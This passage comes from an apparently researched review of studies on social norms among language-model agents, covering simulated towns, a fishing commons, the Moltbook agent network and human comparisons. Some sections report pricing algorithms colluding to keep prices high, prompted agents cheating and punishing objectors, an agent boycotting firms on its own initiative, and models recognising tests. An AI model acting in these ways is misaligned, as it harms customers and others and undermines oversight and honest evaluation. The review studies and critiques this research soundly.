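| 2 | 419 interactions | 926 interactions |
| 10 | 615 interactions | 190 interactions |

The groups behind the figure of 190 had settled on several local conventions rather than a single shared one. A group also counted as settled once the number of words in use was close to the number at the end of the run, so a group that was still slowly merging could count. Local conventions create a practical difficulty for a newcomer, because its immediate neighbours may agree perfectly on a word that agents a few links away never use.

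### A town where some agents campaign for norms

Rules about smoking or tipping are much more complex than arbitrary words. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui et al., 2024) describes CRSEC, an early attempt to have agents develop such rules. The researchers placed ten agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a café in Smallville, a simulated town. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", which began with personal norms and tried to persuade others to adopt them. The other seven had no norms, only preferences, such as liking or disliking smoking in public or loud talking.

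An agent picks up possible norms from conversations and from its thoughts about what it sees. It checks that each one fits what it heard or thought, is new, has the right label and doesn't conflict with norms it already holds. The agent stores the norms that pass, and the software reminds it of them when it plans and acts. Carlos, a smoker, heard complaints at 9:00 and 9:12. By 9:17 he had stored a rule against smoking indoors, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

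Ren and colleagues measured acceptance as the share of agents that had stored a norm, and adherence as the share whose plans and actions complied with it. By the end of the second day, both measures were 100% for not smoking indoors and being quiet in public. These two norms and a third, tipping after meals, took hold in all five runs.

The design makes such high figures fairly likely. The conflict check compares a new norm with the agent's stored norms, not its preferences, and ordinary agents start with no stored norms, so Carlos's love of smoking couldn't block the rule. GPT-4's training data presumably also included a great deal about why people shouldn't smoke indoors.

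Tipping is a better test, because five agents favoured it and five opposed it. Two of the three campaigners were in favour, and Ren and colleagues credit them with the result. Tipping won all five runs, which would happen only 3% of the time if each side had an even chance in every run, so something gave it an advantage. That may have been the campaigners, or the models may tend to treat tipping as normal. A run with two campaigners against tipping would have helped to show which.

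Thirty people also rated samples of the agents' output. They gave the agents 5.8 out of 7 for identifying norms in conversations and 5.1 for identifying them from observation, where the agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of extracting a norm from it. The agents apparently learned norms better from conversation than from observation.

### A lake where agents vote on the rule

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave their agents a shared stock of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining stock R grows by

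rR(1 − R/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. A lake with room for 100 tonnes recovers fastest when it holds 50. It then gains 5 tonnes a round in the harsh setting, where r is 0.2, and 15 in the rich one, where r is 0.6. If the group keeps catching more than the lake can replace, the stock collapses, but agents that catch too little starve. The agents don't know the formula.

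In each round, agents can pay to punish another agent, and they see how well some of the others are doing. They also propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them, and the software announces the winning rule to everyone. The vote works as a classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, but no individual acts as the chieftain.

Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about others, or both to find out what each contributed. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a maximum of 50. Those that could only see how others were doing lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. In some conditions, groups that could only vote did better than groups with both, perhaps because agents who could see others' results imitated whoever had caught the most fish. Results with voting alone differed widely between models. GPT-4o groups lasted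 16.7 rounds, while groups running on the other two models averaged 32.3.

Gupta and colleagues measured how long a group lasted before the stock collapsed or an agent starved, and how close its catch came to the best sustainable one. The agents themselves judged whether someone had broken the rule. None of these figures is a compliance rate, because a group could empty the lake by perfectly following its own vote to take as much as possible, or survive despite breaking a strict limit every day.

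Gupta and colleagues also turned each agent's norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar these were within a group. This doesn't show whether agents follow the norms they express. Claude Sonnet 4 groups had some of the most similar norms and Llama groups some of the least. Whether the agents started out selfish or altruistic made little difference compared with the choice of model.

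## Moltbook: norms among AI agents outside a scripted experiment

Moltbook is a public social network, modelled on the discussion site Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote and humans may only watch. Unlike in the café and lake experiments, no researcher chooses the agents' circumstances or decides when the run ends. Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026 and, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), built it largely with an AI assistant. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it that March and hired Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr. Moltbook is still running. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, covers more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

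The agents post in topic communities called submolts. If the members of a submolt share a norm, they may have learned it there or already had it when they joined, and most of the evidence so far fits both explanations.

### How much humans steered the agents

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program installed on the owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner adds Moltbook as an add-on, and the agent then regularly downloads a checklist from the site and follows it, reading the feed and optionally commenting or posting. So although no experimenter sets the norms, the site's operator sends every agent the same instructions.

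Owners can also tell their agents what to post. For a while people could even post as somebody else's agent, because of a security flaw. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how often humans intervened by measuring how regularly each agent posted:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts on a timer should have similar gaps between posts and therefore a low score, while human prompting should make the gaps irregular. Li classes agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those that score above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of six widely publicised episodes, such as the founding of a crustacean religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

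The 54.8% is probably too high. On 5 February, during Li's two-week window, the checklist changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then exactly every 30 minutes for six would score 1.2 and count as human-influenced, despite following its timer perfectly. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents were irregular because they acted in bursts, with actions often less than a second apart, which no human could do.

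Li checks the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular agents came back first. But owners had to log their agents back in, so the order may show only that irregular agents had more attentive owners. A regular agent may also be under human influence, since an owner can write its instructions once and leave it running.

### Communities with a recurring format

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for norms in a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They used an algorithm to group posts with similar meanings within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts, producing 861 clusters. A language model then judged whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster followed a norm. It judged that they did in 406 clusters, and 130 of the 189 communities (69%) had at least one such cluster.

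The judge's instructions defined a norm as a format for writing posts, such as a required tag or a fixed order of fields, and included no check for whether anyone objected to posts without the format. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a format that nobody enforces is only a habit, like the stars that some members used in the debate experiment.

The figure for communities also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because a community counts as having a norm if the judge sees one in any of its clusters. Communities had 4.6 clusters on average. If the judge wrongly saw a norm in 10% of clusters, about 38% of communities of that size would appear to have one.

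Feng and colleagues checked the judge against posts for mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook. These posts all contain a line of code that software can detect. The clusters that the judge described as token posts consisted almost entirely of mbc-20 posts, and the other clusters contained almost none. The judge can therefore recognise a rigid template, but this check doesn't measure how well it recognises looser conventions.

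A single script could also generate a whole cluster, and the study doesn't report how many agents contributed to each cluster. The best evidence of a local norm would be agents changing their format when they move to another community, but 85.6% of agents took part in only one.

### Complaints about unwanted posts

On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 token posts, 96% of that day's total. Some appeared in communities unrelated to tokens. Feng and colleagues searched these communities for posts that discussed the token posts in ordinary language, and classified each as a complaint or a neutral remark. One complaint was that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

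| Communities not about tokens | Total | Discussed the token posts | Complained at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received token posts | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Received none | 113 | 60 | 30 |

The study's headline figure is that 70% of the invaded communities that discussed the posts complained (21 of 30). Those 21 are 45% of all the invaded communities. The 70% also depends on how much each community talked. Overall, 34% of the 886 posts about the invasion were complaints, and at that rate a community with three such posts would have a 72% chance of at least one complaint.

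Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints from communities without token posts as enforcement across community boundaries. A simpler possibility is that agents saw the token posts in their feeds and complained about them wherever they happened to post. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the code.

These complaints were also weak sanctions. They were separate posts, not replies to the offending agents, and there is no evidence that those agents read them. Many of the offenders may have been simple scripts that couldn't have responded.

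### Warnings about risky instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied whether agents use replies to challenge posts containing potentially unsafe instructions. Their data cover 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents.

They scored each post by counting its instructional words and phrases, such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", and dividing the count by the post's length. They classed any post that scored above zero as "action-inducing", and 18.4% of posts did. They also sorted the comments by keyword, and counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

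Agents enforced norms more often when replying to action-inducing posts than when replying to other posts. Endorsements were slightly less common, and insults were rare in replies to both kinds of post. Manik and Wang call the difference in norm enforcement significant but report no statistical test.

The Action-Inducing Risk Score counts posts as action-inducing whether or not the action is risky. "We should be kind to new agents" would count, and so would "You must never run unknown code". If another agent replied to the second post that unknown code is risky, the keyword method would count the reply as a norm-enforcing challenge, even though the two agents agree. Posts about software are also likely to contain both instructions and talk of safety, which could produce the whole pattern.

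Even a genuine warning might come from an agent's training rather than from Moltbook, because developers train language models to caution people about unsafe actions. To get a baseline, researchers could show the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook. If the models warned just as often there, the warnings would not be evidence of a norm that the agents had developed together.

### Agents that mostly stayed the same

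*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested more directly whether agents change through contact with others. It used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February, the day before the flood of token posts.

One test asked whether agents learn from votes. For each run of ten posts, they identified the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the first group and less like the second. They measured this as

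net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

Suppose an agent's average distance from its low-scoring posts rises from 0.20 to 0.24, while its distance from its high-scoring posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Its net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05), or 0.09. The actual net progress values clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the scores were randomly shuffled among the posts.

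Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing didn't become more like the post it had commented on. Agents also didn't move towards the site's average content as they wrote more.

These results make it unlikely that ordinary contact strongly influenced what agents wrote about, but they are weaker evidence about sanctions. Agents seldom downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days and counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with 3.2 million upvotes. More than half of posts had no upvotes. When most of an agent's posts have the same score, the "top" and "bottom" three are partly arbitrary, and the agent can learn little from them. Movement towards the site's average is also a poor measure of whether an agent has learned one community's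 norm.

Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about votes. In 71% of the agents they tested, posts became less like the agent's profile after its most upvoted post, and they attribute this change to the upvotes. But they also found that agents generally drift away from their profiles over time. Their comparison had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of votes from this drift. Li, Li and Zhou largely could, because they shuffled the scores.

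Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders on Moltbook. The most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations, including who was most influential, only one received comments that pointed to real accounts or posts, and those comments disagreed with each other.

### An operator's checklist and missing disapproval

The checklist is the closest thing Moltbook has to an authority. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the files. They conclude that strict limits and explicit steps in the checklist change behaviour immediately, while general advice elsewhere in the files has little effect.

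Some of the changes are less clear than this suggests. On 8 February the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first day, and their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. But a surge of token posts began the next day and may have brought in agents that rarely commented. The average number of posts hardly changed and, at 3.6, was still above the supposed limit.

After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in Moltbook's largest community, such posts fell by 83% in a week. Their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts fell by nearly as much. Around 1 March, agents received a new checklist with an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. But the week before had been unusually busy, and daily posts remained above their mid-February level.

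If agents do follow the checklist, they are following an instruction, which is different from recognising an authority that the group supports. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce community norms. There was a lack of downvotes, and a classifier found disagreement in only 0.01% of the relations between messages. That figure seems too low, since Feng and colleagues' language model found insults or hostility in 3.6% of comments even under posts that contained none. The classifier learned from human debates, so it may miss the way agents object.

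The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. The 305 complaints that Feng and colleagues found are real objections, but they make up about 0.03% of the posts in their data. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured votes and replies, which would not have captured complaints made in separate posts.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

Recurring posts and objections have several possible causes, which predict different things:

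| Possible cause | How it could work on Moltbook | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Models already know how to format posts and object to spam | The same models do so outside Moltbook |
| Similar instructions | The site's files advise agents to correct wrong posts | Behaviour changes across communities when the files change |
| Human direction | An owner tells an agent to complain or supplies a template | The owner's instructions mention it |
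| Learning from the community | An agent notices what others punish and adjusts | The agent changes after a sanction, more than similar agents that nobody sanctioned |

To test for learning, researchers would need to follow particular agents before and after someone criticised them, as NormGym does under controlled conditions. They could then estimate

effect of criticism = change among criticised agents − change among similar uncriticised agents

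For example, suppose token posts fall from 40% to 25% of the criticised agents' output, and from 40% to 30% of the other agents' output. The criticism would account for 5 percentage points of the 15-point fall. The two groups would need similar recent histories, because critics tend to speak up when an agent is at its worst, and that agent would probably have improved somewhat without criticism.

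Researchers would also need to know whether the agent saw the criticism, because an agent can't learn from replies it never reads, even if it is good at interpreting sanctions. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies until about 1 March.

Randomly choosing which violations receive a warning would make the comparison much stronger. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that when researchers randomised votes on a human platform, a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. On Moltbook, even a randomised warning could affect an agent indirectly, if its owner read the warning and rewrote the agent's instructions. To rule this out, researchers would need the agents' instructions and memory files, which OpenClaw agents keep on their owners' computers and which aren't in the public data.

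## What simulated compliance can and cannot show about human norms

A company might use the compliance rate from a simulated community to predict whether an agent will fit into a real workplace or market. A social scientist might use the same simulation to explain how people learn norms. The prediction and the explanation need different evidence, because an agent can behave predictably without learning norms the way people do.

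To test the prediction, researchers would score several agents in a simulation, place the same agents in real communities and check whether the high scorers break fewer norms there. None of the teams behind the orchard, debate and NormGym experiments took this step. It matters because real communities present a different mix of situations. If a share wᵢ of an agent's decisions are of type i, and the agent complies with the norm in a fraction cᵢ of those, its overall compliance rate is

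Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

Suppose one agent complies 95% of the time when everyone agrees about the norm and 40% of the time when people disagree, while a more cautious agent complies 90% and 80% of the time, respectively. The cautious agent scores lower in a village where all the neighbours agree. But in a job where people disagree about 30% of the decisions, it would comply 87% of the time and the first agent 78.5%.

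To explain human norms, a simulation has to do more than reproduce people's behaviour. In the orchard, a program that only copied its neighbours would have matched or beaten the normative module. The evidence would be stronger if the same change, such as a new announcement from an authority, had the same effects on agents and people. The simulated group would also need a norm that its members themselves maintain.

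### When a regularity among language models is a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define norms by how a group behaves, without assuming that its members think like people. They borrow this approach from research on animals. On their definition, a regularity is a norm if it meets three criteria:

1. Members of a community behave alike in some respect.
2. They maintain this likeness by how they react to one another. Each member must act as if it cares about something, which Anagnou and Salge call a stake, and the others must be able to help or harm that stake. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink from the same pool don't meet this criterion, because the landscape alone explains their behaviour.
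3. Similar communities could have settled on something else. High-speed trading firms don't meet this criterion. Each firm's faster connection hurts its rivals, but every market with the same design ends up in the same race.

Researchers can test each criterion. They can measure whether behaviour becomes more uniform, stop members from rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the regularity disappears, and run the system many times to see whether the outcomes differ.

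Anagnou and Salge's main example of a convention that qualifies is the naming game. The agents converge on a letter, an agent can make its partner lose 50 points by using a different one, and separate groups settle on different letters. Anagnou and Salge consider the last point weak, because groups settle on some letters much more often than others. They also say the convention no longer qualifies when groups are so large that they always settle on the same letter.

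They judged the middle criterion from the rules of the game and did not remove the points to see whether the convention would disappear. Models that tend to copy their partners might agree on a letter even if matching earned them nothing, in which case the points would not be what maintains the convention.

Under Hadfield and Weingast's theory, by contrast, the convention in the naming game is not a norm. An agent loses points because two letters don't match, but nobody classifies its choice as wrong and no third party penalises it.

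By Anagnou and Salge's criteria, the established villagers in Skymeadow don't have a norm among themselves either. They would keep picking the same fruit if all the criticism stopped, because they are scripted to. The scripted agents in NormGym are similar. This hardly matters for testing whether a newcomer can detect a rule, but it means neither experiment can show how a group maintains a norm.

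Where an agent's stake comes from also matters. In the naming game, the experimenters told the agents to maximise their points. The game therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one. Anagnou and Salge contrast such instructions with "emulated stakes", which models acquire in training. A model may act as if it cares about agreeing with others because it learned from text by people who did care.

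They use this idea to explain an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which models gave up correct answers after reading that several participants had given the same wrong one. The participants were lines of text that couldn't react, so the models' conformity wasn't a norm. Training the models to follow instructions reduced their conformity, sharply in two model families and slightly in two others, which suggests that the conformity came from the earlier training on human text. Such a model could reproduce a famous result about human conformity without being under the pressure that people felt.

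### What a valid simulation of people requires

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for simulations that make claims about people. The table applies them to some of the experiments on norms:

| Principle | What it requires | How an experiment could fall short as a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | The naming game uses identical copies of one model |
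| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | A prompt reports that nine experts answered "no" |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | Each conformity question starts with a fresh prompt |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | Agents with private objections receive the goal of fitting in |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | Most models recognise the naming game as a coordination game |
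| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | The orchard has no human participants |

They applied these principles to 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. As part of this audit, they gave six models the instructions from each study and asked what the study was testing. The models recognised the experiment 65% of the time on average. They did so 84% of the time for studies of conformity and peer influence, and 60% of the time for studies of norms, compliance and sanctions, although the 60% figure seems to rest on only ten studies.

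The models also classified about half of the studies as steering their agents towards the expected result. This estimate is much less reliable, because one model flagged 27% of the studies and another flagged 72%. In an earlier version of the audit, Ren and colleagues' café town failed two principles, for steering its agents and for being recognisable, and passed the other four.

Zhou and colleagues then reran five published experiments with the apparent flaws removed. None of the five was about norms, but the experiment on following the herd comes close:

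| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | The share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Balance in friendships, where a friend's enemy should be an enemy | Agents worked out who was friendly from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing a message along a chain | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
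| Following the herd | A discussion replaced a tally of other agents' answers | The odds of switching answers fell by about a third |
| Growth of a social network | Conversations replaced a list of how many friends each agent had | A few agents still attracted many of the friendships |

Four of the five results therefore became weaker. In the friendship experiment, letting the agents talk made almost no difference by itself. The result weakened when Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents varied profiles and made the theory harder to recognise. Some agents in the original version had cited the theory while deciding whom to like. These citations are better evidence of a problem than the audit's recognition rates, because a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it acts.

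The reruns show that the original results depended on the instructions, but they don't show that the new results are closer to human behaviour. Without the instruction to show confirmation bias, for example, the agents demanded independent verification, and nearly all groups rejected false scientific claims within five rounds. Human groups seem unlikely to do the same. Researchers would have to compare both versions with people to find out which is more realistic.

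Gupta and colleagues made this kind of comparison before using their simulated lake to study how norms develop. They didn't give the agents explicit rewards, and they checked that the simulation reproduced some known findings about people. This is stronger support than agreement with a theory. But if the models' training data included those findings, the match would be weaker evidence than it seems. Findings made after the models' training ended would be a harder test.

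Zhou and colleagues exempt studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves, so their principles aren't objections to using the orchard or NormGym to test AI agents. Unawareness of being tested still matters for predicting what an agent will do, because a model that recognises a test of norms may attend more closely to its neighbours than it would during an ordinary task.

### How people respond to a court and to an adult

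Research on people can show what a realistic simulation would have to reproduce. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, people form beliefs about norms by observing what others do and say, hearing summaries such as poll results, and noticing what institutions decide. The experiments with language models vary all three, through neighbours' harvests, reports of what nine experts answered, and chieftains' announcements.

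Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the 2015 ruling that established a right to same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Before the ruling, they showed people an invented expert opinion that a favourable decision was very likely or very unlikely. People who read that it was likely perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and were more supportive themselves.

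A survey of 1,063 people, conducted in five waves before and after the real Supreme Court ruling, found that perceived public support rose but people's own attitudes didn't change. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that perceived support rose regardless of political ideology.

The survey is weaker evidence about the cause, because the whole country heard about the ruling at once, which left no comparison group. People may have trusted the Court to know which way public opinion was moving, but they could also see the public celebrations, as Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* points out. The institution and the community were sending the same message, much as in the rival-chieftains experiment.

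A stable average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Another study, reported by the news site Inverse, found that anti-gay bias rose after the ruling in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves. People also don't always take a court's decision as a sign of public opinion. After the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, people perceived more public support for abortion than before.

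An experiment with agents could reproduce this only if it separately measured what an agent does, what it thinks is right and what it believes the others think. The orchard measures only the agent's actions. YS also recorded private opinions, but it set the agents' belief about what most people thought instead of measuring it, and that is the belief that changed after the marriage ruling. Researchers could easily ask each agent, before and after an announcement, what share of the group it thinks agrees.

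Simulated groups may also make norms look too stable. YS raises this concern because a lone dissenter rarely set off wider dissent among the agents, whereas studies of people have found that revealing what others privately think can change behaviour quickly.

In *Bigger knows better*, Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010) studied whom young children learn rules from. They showed 24 three-year-olds and 24 four-year-olds videos of a man and a four-year-old boy playing unfamiliar games in different ways. In a game called daxing, one of them pushed a block across a board with a stick, while the other tilted the board so that the block slid. Each told the other, "No, this is how daxing goes."

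The children then had a turn and copied the man much more often than the boy. Next, a puppet called Max played the game, and the children protested more when he played the boy's way than when he played the man's. The two age groups did not differ reliably. A child who took the man's demonstration as a personal command, or just liked his method, would have had no reason to correct Max. Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that the children took the man's way to be the correct way for everyone.

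The main tests of language models have no equivalent of Max, so they can't distinguish an agent that thinks everyone should pick apples from one that only picks apples itself. The experimenters could measure this in Skymeadow by bringing in another newcomer that breaks the rule and recording whether the agent under test objects.

The man resembles an expert more than a chieftain, because nobody in the videos follows him or punishes the boy. Without evidence about how other people play, it is sensible for children to start by assuming that an adult knows better, but they can abandon that assumption. Rakoczy and colleagues cite a study in which children came to prefer a reliable child's words to an unreliable adult's, and another in which they relied more on children for questions about toys. Studies that attach titles to language models could likewise give the expert a record of mistakes and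 test whether the models stop deferring.

The children may have preferred the man partly for reasons other than his age, since every child saw the same man and the same boy. But when the two gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the children chose each name about equally often, although an earlier study had found that children preferred words from adults. So even in people, the influence of an authority depends on what they are learning.

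### A purchasing agent with two authorities

Anagnou and Salge give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. Its instructions are to "get a good deal", and it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, but nobody scores it on either. Suppose a court has ruled that the government may not punish a supplier for criticising it, but an official privately asks the firm to drop the supplier anyway.

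In the orchard, a newcomer can settle a conflict between authorities by checking which one its neighbours follow. Suppose the purchasing agent learns that eight of ten similar firms have dropped the supplier. Sarkar and colleagues' module would probably give more weight to the official, because the official's request predicted the firms' behaviour better than the judgment did. But the firms may have complied because they feared losing their permits. If they don't think the supplier did anything wrong, and wouldn't shun a firm that kept buying from it, the official can retaliate but doesn't determine what the community counts as a violation. An agent would need to know why the firms complied as well as how many did.

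The agent also belongs to several groups at once. The firm has a purchasing policy, the industry has customs, and the supplier may be based in a country with different laws. One group may require an act that another forbids. Skymeadow, by contrast, is a single village where one rule covers every harvest that counts.

Sanctions would be much harder to interpret too. In NormGym, the red X is immediate and public. Here, the official's request is private, so the agent can't tell who else received one, and the penalty for refusing might be a failed inspection months later. If the agent makes 40 purchases a week and the inspection comes after six months, any of more than 1,000 purchases could be the cause. The agent may also never learn that a contract went elsewhere because of something it did.

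The agent must also decide whether to sanction anyone itself, either by reporting the official or by no longer buying from firms that ignored the court. Neither the orchard nor NormGym tests whether an agent knows when enforcement is its job. This is a serious gap, because a purchasing agent that boycotted firms on its own initiative could do a lot of damage if it had misunderstood the situation. Its employer might reasonably want it to refer the matter to a person instead.

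### When the norm is harmful

If firms in an industry began to shun anyone who still bought from a particular supplier, dropping that supplier would become a norm. A purchasing agent could then achieve a perfect compliance rate by helping to punish a critic of the government, in defiance of a court.

Programs can develop harmful norms without an authority imposing them. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep their prices above the competitive level. When one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it with a temporary price war. The price they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, so the pattern appears to meet all of Anagnou and Salge's criteria for a norm. A new algorithm that learned this pattern would be following the group's norm well, even though the norm makes customers pay more.

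In another experiment, the researchers prompted language-model agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and those who punished cheating were punished themselves. An agent that followed the group's example in those runs would have cheated and helped to punish anyone who objected.

Compliance can also sustain a norm that few people want, such as heavy drinking among students who privately dislike it. Each student who joins in makes drinking look more popular than it is, and an agent that copied the students would add to the misleading evidence. The agent would serve them better by finding out what they privately think.

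Defenders of normative competence can reply that competence means understanding a norm correctly, and that whether to comply is a separate question. An honest employee in a corrupt office needs to understand the unwritten rules about bribes, if only to avoid taking part, and needs to know who would help and what the consequences of refusing would be. An agent that can't understand a harmful norm is unlikely to resist it effectively, and may follow it without noticing.

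This reply is largely right, but it fits some definitions of competence better than others. Sarkar and colleagues define competence to include an incentive to punish violations, so an agent that correctly identified the norm against the supplier but refused to enforce it might count as less competent than one that helped enforce it.

It also means a compliance rate isn't enough. An agent that misunderstands a norm and one that understands it but refuses to follow it can both score 0%. Researchers could tell them apart by asking each agent what the group enforces and what would happen to a violator, and comparing its answers with its behavior. NormGym's written beliefs already provide part of this information.

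To decide whether to comply, an agent needs a standard from outside the group, such as the law, a moral principle or the wishes of the person it works for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that research has often blurred the differences between moral, social and legal norms by treating norms mainly as constraints on behaviour. A compliance rate also blurs these differences, because it gives equal weight to the rule about the lightning bolt and the rule about the supplier.

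An agent that rejected every norm it couldn't justify would also be a nuisance, because people would find it rude if it ignored their customs about greetings and dress. An agent has to distinguish pointless norms from harmful ones, and experiments that use only arbitrary norms can't test whether it does.

### What simple simulations can isolate

Simple simulations are still useful because they can separate causes that occur together in the real world. The Supreme Court issued its 2015 marriage ruling amid celebrations and news coverage, and nobody can repeat that year without them to isolate the ruling's effect. In Skymeadow, an experimenter can remove either the chieftain's announcement or the criticism while keeping the other, and run each version a hundred times. The experimenter also knows exactly what the norm is, whereas researchers studying Moltbook had to work out whether there was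 one.

Researchers could add the purchasing agent's difficulties one at a time in the same way. They might start with a court whose judgments every firm follows, then add an official who disagrees. Next they could make the official's request private, or delay the penalties by 10, 100 or 1,000 purchases. If the agent failed only when penalties were delayed, its developers would know to work on that, whereas a realistic simulation with every complication at once would show only that the agent had failed.

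Artificial incentives aren't a decisive objection to such experiments either, since laboratory studies of people often use them too. But Anagnou and Salge argue that researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what a language model will act as if it cares about when nobody is scoring it. To learn more, they suggest replaying the logs of agents already at work. Researchers could block the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another in the replay and see whether a regularity in their behaviour persists. They would have to measure what the agents do rather than what they say, because an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and then break it again.

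A simple simulation can show that a cause can produce an effect, but not that it did so in people. For example, Köster and colleagues showed that a pointless taboo can help a group of learning agents enforce a useful one. Anthropologists and historians would have to determine whether this is why human societies have pointless taboos. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) provides a checklist for deciding what a simulation can contribute, given how plausible its mechanisms are.

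The village is also simple enough for human volunteers to play. They could join Skymeadow as newcomers, hear the same announcements and complaints as GPT-4, and choose a fruit after Ophilia and her rival swap crops. If the people switched to Ophilia's new crop and the agent kept picking apples, we would know that the two had learned different things from the same neighbours, even if both had complied perfectly until then.
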